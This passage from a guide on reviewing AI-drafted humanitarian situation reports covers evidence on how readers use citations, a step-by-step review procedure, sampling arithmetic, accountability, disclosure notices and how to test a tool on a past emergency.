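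There is also good evidence that links raise trust just by being there. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, with links for some people and without them for others. The links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them. Broken or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones.

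In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers. But among all the people who saw AI answers, those who trusted them more spent less time evaluating them. Li and Aral measured trust in the answers and didn't ask anyone to find an error, so the experiment can't show how many false claims people would have accepted because of the links.

These results are compatible because real sources can correct the people who read them and still reassure those who don't. Even in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to a wrong answer made people more confident in their final choice, although most of those choices were still wrong.

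Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, and that five citations raised it no more than one did. According to their abstract, even random citations, taken from other people's questions, raised trust. The detailed results are less clear, because people trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. When people had checked the citations, answers with random ones scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant web address may have been enough to cancel the added trust, but about nine times out of ten, people didn't look.

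Missing sources can also serve as a warning. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had none. Tools that attach the nearest matching passage to every claim remove this warning, so readers can tell a weak claim from a strong one only by opening the passage.

Even experts can trust a wrong answer too much when it comes with a helpful-looking picture. *VArify* (2026), which introduces a system for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study that found this among experts in knowledge graphs, which are diagrams of how facts connect. An elaborate inspection view could have the same effect.

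### Professionals who check AI drafts

People who sign a text in their own field might be more careful than paid volunteers answering trivia questions. In the closest test, which comes from medicine, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that the researchers then checked whether the physicians had edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

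All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 participants didn't deal with an error adequately, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. If these ranges are for individual drafts, at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left its error in. Seventy-five per cent of participants considered the drafts safe.

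This was a small simulation of a task without citations, so it shows how well professionals review AI drafts in general. It suggests that people who know the field and are responsible for the text may still not check it carefully. Edits are also weak evidence of a careful check, since someone can polish a sentence without questioning its content.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review of notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. A clinician who was at the appointment can check the note against memory, but someone reviewing a report on Belmora probably wasn't there when the district disaster office counted people in the shelters, so they depend on the source passage.

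Both *For the record* and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* warn that missing information, which has no citation to open, is harder to notice than wrong information.

People make more errors when they are stressed or rushed, and also when they are under very little stress. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reproduces estimates from 1983 of how much stress multiplies ordinary error rates. The estimates are old and aren't about AI, but they suggest that errors are more likely in a situation report written on the first night after an earthquake, when everyone is in a hurry, and in the fortieth weekly update on a long crisis, when the reviewer expects it to look much like the previous one.

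### What is known about aid workers

Several surveys have asked aid workers about AI, but they mainly report on use and rules, not whether people check AI output. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *The humanitarian sector’s AI paradox* reports a 2025 survey in which 70 per cent of 2,539 respondents used AI daily or weekly, while 21.8 per cent of organisations had a formal policy. The January 2026 follow-up, reported in the Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026), found that use had grown a little and that fewer than one in ten respondents worked in an organisation where AI was widely integrated.

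These figures suggest that many aid workers have no official rule requiring them to open a source before passing on what an AI wrote, but they don't show how often people do so. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025) also defines "shadow AI" in its glossary as AI that employees use without their organisation's approval. If a colleague writes part of a report this way and doesn't mention it, the reviewer won't know that part needs a different kind of check.

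Working conditions probably make checking less likely. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* attributes the spread of AI to shrinking funds, growing reporting requirements and exhausted teams. Exhausted teams have little time to compare drafts with their sources.

Research on the reports themselves doesn't show whether people open the sources and catch errors. Decostanzi and colleagues had humanitarian experts rate whole reports, and Kumar compared the content of machine-written and professional ones. SmartBook's editing study recorded what one analyst changed, but without a list of known errors it can't show what the analyst missed. LSE (2026) examined document summarising at ACCORD, a research unit of the Austrian Red Cross, to develop a framework for responsible AI use. Summarising documents is close to drafting situation reports,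 but the framework doesn't test whether people catch errors.

In other fields, people open few sources when checking is optional, and they catch more errors when the evidence is next to the claim. The same is probably true of aid workers, since these results appear in quite different tasks and there is no obvious reason they would differ.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. An analyst who has covered Sudan for years may notice a wrong place name without opening anything, and someone whose agency will act on a figure has more reason to check it than a volunteer earning a few dollars. But reviewers may also catch fewer errors, because a situation report is far longer than the texts in these experiments and its errors are rarer. The AI was wrong half the time in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, whereas most claims had full support in the evaluation of the ISI tool. A reviewer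 who has opened 15 good citations in a row may not read the sixteenth closely.

An agency could run the missing trial fairly cheaply. It could plant 20 errors in old drafts and ask staff to check them in the time they would normally have. Half would see source passages beside the claims, and half would see only links to documents. The agency should record which sources people opened and which errors they corrected, because the remedy depends on which step failed. If people never opened the source, the problem may be a lack of time or an awkward screen. If they opened it but missed the error, highlighting the differences between the claim and the source might help more.

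### Whether a few careful readers can protect everyone

Citations could still be useful even if hardly anyone opens them, because one person who finds an error can get it corrected for everyone. The Myanmar Information Management Unit did something like this when it flagged the government propaganda in GANNET. The 45 participants who opened links in every task, 15 per cent of the total, are also encouraging. If aid workers behaved similarly, a randomly chosen team of five would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one person who always opens links.

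The number of readers matters a great deal here. If r is the chance that one reader catches and reports a particular error, and n is the number of readers, then:

> chance that someone reports it = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose 1 per cent of readers open the relevant source, roughly as on Google. As assumed earlier, 80 per cent of them read the right passage and 60 per cent of those see the mismatch. If one in ten of the people who see it writes to the agency, r is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.00048.

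| Readers | Chance that at least one reports the error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2% |
| 300 | 13% |
| 3,000 | 76% |

ReliefWeb has about 300 visitors a year for each report it publishes, so the middle row may be roughly right for an ordinary public report. The true chance could easily be lower, because Google's 1 per cent is for opening any source on the page, and a situation report may have a hundred of them. The formula also treats readers as independent, but an error subtle enough to fool one reader will tend to fool others. A correction may also come after people have repeated the figure or acted on it, as happened with the death toll in Derna.

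If Li and Aral's findings apply to situation reports, even readers who never click will trust a claim more, and be more willing to pass it on, because it has a link, whether or not the link is any good. Citations would then give a report authority it hasn't earned.

The problem is more serious when fewer links support their claims. If nearly all of them do, readers who trust the report because of its citations will usually be right to. With the ISI tool, about one claim in six had no support, and the links on those claims would have looked the same as the others.

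So outside readers offer some protection against errors in a widely read public report, though it is slow and unreliable. Under the same assumptions, if an internal report has a dozen readers, the chance that any of them reports a given error is about half of 1 per cent. Citations in such a report do very little to prevent errors unless someone has the job of opening them.

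## Reviewing a draft before it is released

A reviewer with a deadline rarely has time to open every source, so the order of the checks matters. It makes sense to look first for mistakes that could spoil the whole report, then check the figures people are most likely to act on, and then sample the rest.

### A procedure for the reviewer

The steps below assume a tool that displays the source passage beside each claim. They also work with a tool that links only to whole documents, but take much longer.

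1. Confirm the document set and its dates. Look for a bulletin that failed to load, a report on an earlier emergency, or a regular publisher whose latest update is missing. Write down the cut-off date for the report's figures. If a document doesn't belong, remove it and generate the draft again before reading any further.
2. Check every figure for deaths, displacement and need against its passage. It may help to read the passage before the draft's sentence, because someone who has just read "4,200 families" may see what they expect to see in the bulletin. Check the figure everywhere it appears, including headlines, tables and graphs.
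3. Check the place and the population. Read each figure together with its heading, and make sure of whom the count covers. Reports often give separate numbers for people in need, people an agency plans to help and people it has already helped. If the passage gives 9,000 people in need of food and the draft has 9,000 people receiving it, the number is right and the sentence is badly wrong.
4. Look for claims without citations. These include judgements such as "the situation is worsening", and statements that something hasn't happened. "There is no cholera in Tarsk" needs a source that looked for cholera and found none. If the documents just don't mention it, the most the report can state is that the agency had received no reports of cholera by the cut-off date.
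5. Compare the draft with the latest official figures. Kumar's machine-written reports lacked about nine in ten of the official figures.
6. Check a random sample of the remaining claims. Let software pick them, since a person will tend to pick the ones that look odd.
7. Record the corrections and sign. Do this after the last edit, because a change made for length or style can break a claim that the reviewer has already checked.

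ReliefWeb hoped to make official figures easier to use. In a pilot, its partners at Dataminr worked on offering key figures as separate data that other services could use without anyone reading the full document, but staffing changes cut the pilot short. Without such data, someone has to find the official reports and list their figures by hand.

Reviewers can check a draft against local sources as well as official figures. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Ethical AI use and decision making in humanitarian work* (2026) advises aid workers to cross-check AI output against field data and information from partners, give community reports equal standing, and verify in person where possible. In Belmora, calling someone in one of the three villages north of the river could be more useful than spending another hour with the documents.

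The record of corrections can be short. Here is an invented one for Belmora:

| Draft | Source passage | Correction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 families displaced in Belmora district | 4,200 people | Changed to "people" | The model changed the unit |
| 15 deaths in Belmora town | 15 in the district, nine of them in the town | Changed to nine | The model confused the district with the town |
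| The district hospital has reopened | None | Deleted | No source found |

The last column is for whoever maintains the tool. One report that confuses a town with its district might be a chance error, but four in a row suggest a fault in how the tool handles places.

The signature should state which checks were done, such as "Checked all 30 figures for deaths, displacement and need, and ten of the other 70 claims." That helps the person releasing the report judge how thorough the review was, whereas "Reviewed by the information officer" could mean anything from two hours' work to a glance. People often don't open sources when checking is optional, so the tool could also ask for a separate tick beside each key figure instead of one approval for the whole draft. A tick doesn't prove that anyone read the source passage, but it makes skipping the passage a deliberate choice.

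### What a random sample can find

Suppose that a draft contains 100 claims and that 18 of them lack support, which is about the rate in the ISI evaluation. A reviewer checks ten at random. The chance that the first is sound is 82 in 100. If it is, 81 of the remaining 99 are sound, and so on for ten checks:

> chance of finding at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (82/100 × 81/99 × … × 73/91) = 0.88

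On average the reviewer finds only 1.8 of the 18 unsupported claims, even though the chance of finding at least one is 88 per cent. Any particular error, such as a wrong death toll, has a 10 per cent chance of being in the sample.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 88% | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 99% | 3.6 | 14.4 |
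| 50 | Over 99.9% | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 100% | 18 | 0 |

Sampling can therefore show that a draft should be rejected, but correcting the sampled claims doesn't fix the rest of the draft. A reviewer who finds two unsupported claims in ten, corrects them and releases the report has probably missed about 16 others. The right response is to check all the remaining claims, or to find out what went wrong and generate the draft again.

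A clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems. A draft with five unsupported claims would pass ten checks 58 per cent of the time, and one with 24 would pass about 6 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every unsupported claim on reading its passage. If the reviewer recognises only 60 per cent of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 18 unsupported claims falls from 88 to 69 per cent, and the average number found falls to about 1.1.

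A strict rule also rejects some good drafts. If one unsupported claim in a sample of ten is enough to reject a draft, a good draft with only two unsupported claims in 100 will fail 19 per cent of the time. An unnecessary full check roughly one time in five seems acceptable for a report used to decide where food goes. An agency might accept a looser rule for an internal weekly update, as long as it sets the rule before anyone sees the results.

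The procedure above avoids the worst of the problem because the reviewer checks every key figure. Suppose that 30 of the 100 claims are about deaths, displacement or need, and that unsupported claims are equally common among these and the rest. A reviewer who recognises every error and checks all 30, plus ten of the other 70, will find 7.2 unsupported claims on average, the same number as with 40 checks spread at random over the whole draft. But the reviewer will have checked every figure most likely to affect a decision, and the 11 or so unsupported claims that remain will all be in less critical sentences.

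### How existing tools organise review

*SitRep Summary*, an app from the non-profit DataKind, turns a batch of documents about one emergency into a single draft in the style of OCHA's situation reports, with citations, key figures and sometimes a simple graph. DataKind suggests that users gather the latest documents, upload them, remove any that don't belong and generate the draft. It then suggests that they review the draft's citations, figures, assumptions and any notes on confidence, and download the PDF only after a person has reviewed and approved it.

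This covers much of the procedure above, but the app leaves most of the record-keeping to its users. It has no user accounts, so it can hardly record who approved a draft. It also doesn't save the upload history or previous reports, so next week's reviewer can't use it to see what has changed. An agency that adopts the app therefore needs to keep the uploaded files, the draft and the corrections in its own system. DataKind lists review workflows and lasting project spaces as possible future additions.

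Some aid workers may not be allowed to use such an app. The Food Security Cluster's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in IM*, a handbook page for information managers in the group that coordinates food aid, recommends AI for summarising documents such as situation reports. But it restricts official work to UN-endorsed tools and names Microsoft Copilot as the only approved chat tool. It also rules out uploading internal agency analyses and using AI to produce data visualisations. Under these rules, staff would need approval to use SitRep Summary and would probably have to leave out its graph.

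Data Friendly Space describes matching the amount of review to the stakes. For low-stakes background information, reviewers might only flag obvious errors, while text that directly informs policy or resource allocation needs closer attention. Mahanta and Johnson write that GANNET "can" send output through different levels of review, but they don't give the rules for sorting it or report how well the sorting works.

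A situation report is hard to place in one tier because it mixes both kinds of text. A paragraph on Belmora's geography looks like background, but it may give the district's total population, which someone may use to work out what share of people have lost their homes. Sorting individual claims would be safer than sorting whole documents or sections. The tool could put every number in the top tier by default and let a reviewer move harmless ones down.

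At Data Friendly Space, analysts also review output with the technical team before publication, often together with local and national responders. These reviewers may recognise a misleading source or a wrong place name without opening a citation. The review takes several people's time, so a small office might manage it only for the first report of an emergency and for reports that support a funding request.

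The IFRC is also experimenting with AI in its evaluations, which look back at how an operation or programme went. Its evaluation database lists a learning note of 19 February 2026, "AI-Enabled Evaluation Workflow", on a final evaluation. A workflow for evaluations may need changes before it suits situation reports, because evaluators can often return to a source or interview someone again, while the figures in a situation report may be out of date by the time a second person has checked them.

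People need to know when to step in. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026), a short guide written with Data Friendly Space, recommends human involvement at every level of AI use, with defined decision points. For a situation report, two natural points are approving the source documents before the tool starts writing and approving the text before release. A reviewer who sees the material only before release may discover too late that the tool was working from the wrong documents.

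### Who answers for errors

The United Nations' *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025) makes the user or content creator responsible for verifying AI output. It warns that people, dates, facts and research in that output can be fictitious, and tells staff, "You remain accountable". The UN's chief information technology officer sent the guidance to staff of the UN Secretariat, which includes OCHA.

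*A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the burden on organisations. Under its SAFE AI framework, an organisation should name a single responsible owner for each AI system and keep accountability in-house instead of passing it to suppliers. The paper also recommends contracts that give the organisation a right to audit the system. An agency would need that right to investigate a run of bad citations in a tool it had bought.

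The two approaches are compatible, but an agency has to work out who answers for what. A reviewer who had 20 minutes to check 100 claims shouldn't take all the blame for missing one. A fair division might be:

- The reviewer answers for the checks in the signed record.
- The manager who releases the report answers for the whole of it, including the decision to release it after only a partial check.
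- The tool's owner answers for faults that staff have reported and nobody has fixed.

Mahanta and Johnson likewise argue that people are responsible for harm as long as they make the final decisions. They also warn that people who don't understand a system's limits can become "passive validators", and that organisations that discourage disagreement with the AI will get less accurate oversight. So the reviewer needs the authority to hold a report back, even if that means missing a deadline promised to a donor.

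An agency remains responsible for a report after publishing it. ReliefWeb lists the organisation that issued a report as its "source", so readers will expect that organisation to correct any mistakes. McElhinney and colleagues advise agencies to decide in advance what counts as an incident, who will handle it, what would make them pause or withdraw the system, and how they will notify affected people. For a situation report, the plan should also include a list of everyone who received it, because an agency may need a day to reach people who have copied its figures into their own plans, even if it can replace the PDF on its website in five minutes.

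None of this is a common rule for the sector. In *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, a briefing published in March 2026, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue that no sector-wide system for governing AI exists and that agencies' own policies can't fill the gap alone. Many agencies have such policies. The IFRC states in Digital Watch's *International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies* that it launched its first AI guidelines in 2024, and LSE drew up a list of dos and don'ts from the policies of seven humanitarian organisations.

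Donors could push agencies towards a shared standard. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office paid for SAFE AI, and two of its directors urge other donors in the foreword to align their expectations with the framework. But the framework is not binding, so an agency still has to check the conditions of each grant.

### What to tell readers about the use of AI

Several UN bodies have rules or notices about disclosing AI use, though the most specific ones cover material other than situation reports. The United Nations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), a procedure for peacekeeping staff, sets minimum standards for authorisation, accuracy, disclosure and human review, but only for images, audio and video. The Food Security Cluster asks for transparency in all AI-supported work but does not prescribe a notice.

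The trade and development body UNCTAD labels AI translations on its website. Its *Use of artificial intelligence on this website* warns that UNCTAD can't guarantee their complete accuracy and that the English version remains official. This works for translations because a doubtful reader can check the English. A situation report written by AI has no official version, so a similar disclaimer would warn readers without giving them anything to check it against.

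The IFRC's notice on its operational learning summaries, quoted in The Living Library's *Operational Learning*, is more useful. It discloses that AI generated the summaries and names the kinds of report they draw on, such as final reports on emergency operations, so readers can at least tell what sort of evidence was used.

OCHA asks for more on a website where its staff and partners share experimental AI-assisted prototypes. Each prototype must state its owner, purpose, data sources, AI involvement and known limitations. OCHA marks the site as unsuitable for decision-making, so its rule doesn't cover published situation reports, but the same five items would suit them well. A notice for the Belmora report might read:

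> A language model drafted this report for the agency's flood response team from 23 documents dated 9 to 14 March. The district information officer checked every figure for deaths, displacement and need, plus 10 of the other 70 claims. The documents contain no counts from three villages north of the river.

Such a notice takes a minute to write if the reviewer has kept a record. It also exposes a poor review, which gives the agency a reason to do a better one. An agency may prefer to list the reviewer's job title instead of a name if naming staff could put them at risk.

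### Testing a tool on a past emergency

Before relying on a tool, an agency can test it on a past emergency. The agency gives the tool only the documents that were available on a certain day and has it write that day's report. The agency then compares the result with its own report from the time and with what people learned later. Repeating this for three or four dates shows how the tool handles revised figures.

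The agency should test the tool on an emergency that began after the model's training data ends. A famous older disaster is a poor test because the model may have learned the final death toll in training and could get the number right without finding it in the documents. The agency should also turn off web search, or the tool may find articles from after the test date.

The documents should be in the languages staff will use. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, warn that models can perform noticeably worse in languages with little online text, in ways that suppliers' tests don't reveal. One failure they suggest looking for is a dropped negation, which could turn "the road is not open" into "the road is open". People who speak the language are the best judges of such failures.

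Before seeing any drafts, someone who knows the emergency should list the facts a good report would contain on each date. Otherwise, they could easily overlook what a fluent draft leaves out. The table lists what to record during the test.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and document set | The agency needs them to repeat the test after an update |
| Claims with full, partial and no support | Shows how much checking each draft will need |
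| Key figures with the wrong value, date, place or population | These errors are the most likely to mislead decisions |
| Listed facts missing from the draft, and whether the documents contained them | Shows whether to improve the sources or the tool |
| Errors that survive a normal review | Shows whether staff can catch the tool's mistakes in the time they have |
| Minutes spent gathering, writing, checking and correcting | Shows whether the tool saves any time |

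To count the errors that a review misses, the agency has one person review the draft under a realistic deadline, and then has two others check every claim with no time limit. It should run the same full check on reports its staff wrote before it adopted the tool, so that it can compare the error rates. If the tool makes ten errors per report and staff used to make eight, the tool adds only two.

Time needs measuring because people's impressions of it may be wrong. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Humanitarian AI January 2026 pulse survey research briefing note* (2026), 64.6 per cent of respondents felt that AI had improved operational efficiency, up 17.7 percentage points from the previous survey. They may well be right, but AI can also seem efficient to people who get a draft in seconds when someone else has to check it.

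Here is an invented result for a report with 100 claims, with times in minutes:

| Task | By hand | With the tool, checking every claim | With the tool, checking 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering documents | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Writing or generating the draft | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking, at two minutes a claim with the tool | 60 | 200 | 80 |
| Correcting and filling gaps | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 450 | 360 | 240 |

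The tool cuts drafting time by 290 minutes, but checking every claim reduces the saving to 90 minutes. If each check took three minutes instead of two, using the tool would take ten minutes longer than writing by hand. Checking only 40 claims saves 210 minutes, but at the ISI tool's error rate it would leave about 11 unsupported claims in the report. An agency that quotes a time saving should therefore state how much checking it includes. Each half-minute cut from a check saves 50 minutes on a full review, so a better inspection view could help more here than a faster model.

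The agency should decide beforehand what results would make it adopt the tool, change it or give it up. One reasonable condition for adopting it would be that a normal review catches every wrong figure for deaths, displacement or need in the test reports. Failing this test would be a good reason to wait, though passing it with only three or four reports wouldn't prove that the tool is safe.

SAFE AI can help decide how formal the test should be. It sorts uses of AI into three tiers by risk. The lowest is for advisory, easily reversible output that doesn't directly influence decisions about people, and the middle one is for systems that influence priorities or operational decisions. A tool for situation reports seems to belong in the middle tier, because the people who read the reports decide where to send aid. McElhinney and colleagues advise choosing the higher tier when in doubt. For the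 middle tier, they expect a full impact assessment and technical checks with a sign-off before the system goes live, which they estimate typically takes one to two weeks.

After a successful test, the next stage is a small pilot. For a few weeks, staff could write the report as usual while the tool drafts its own version from the same documents, and the agency would publish only the staff's version. This duplicates part of the work, so it suits a long-running crisis better than the first days of a new one. But it exposes problems that a test on old documents can't, such as a source changing its website on the morning of a deadline.

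The results apply only to the conditions that were tested. McElhinney and colleagues recommend a new assessment when the model or the data sources change, when people use the output for new purposes, or when the setting becomes more sensitive. An agency that has kept its test documents, list of facts and scores can rerun the test in a day or two.
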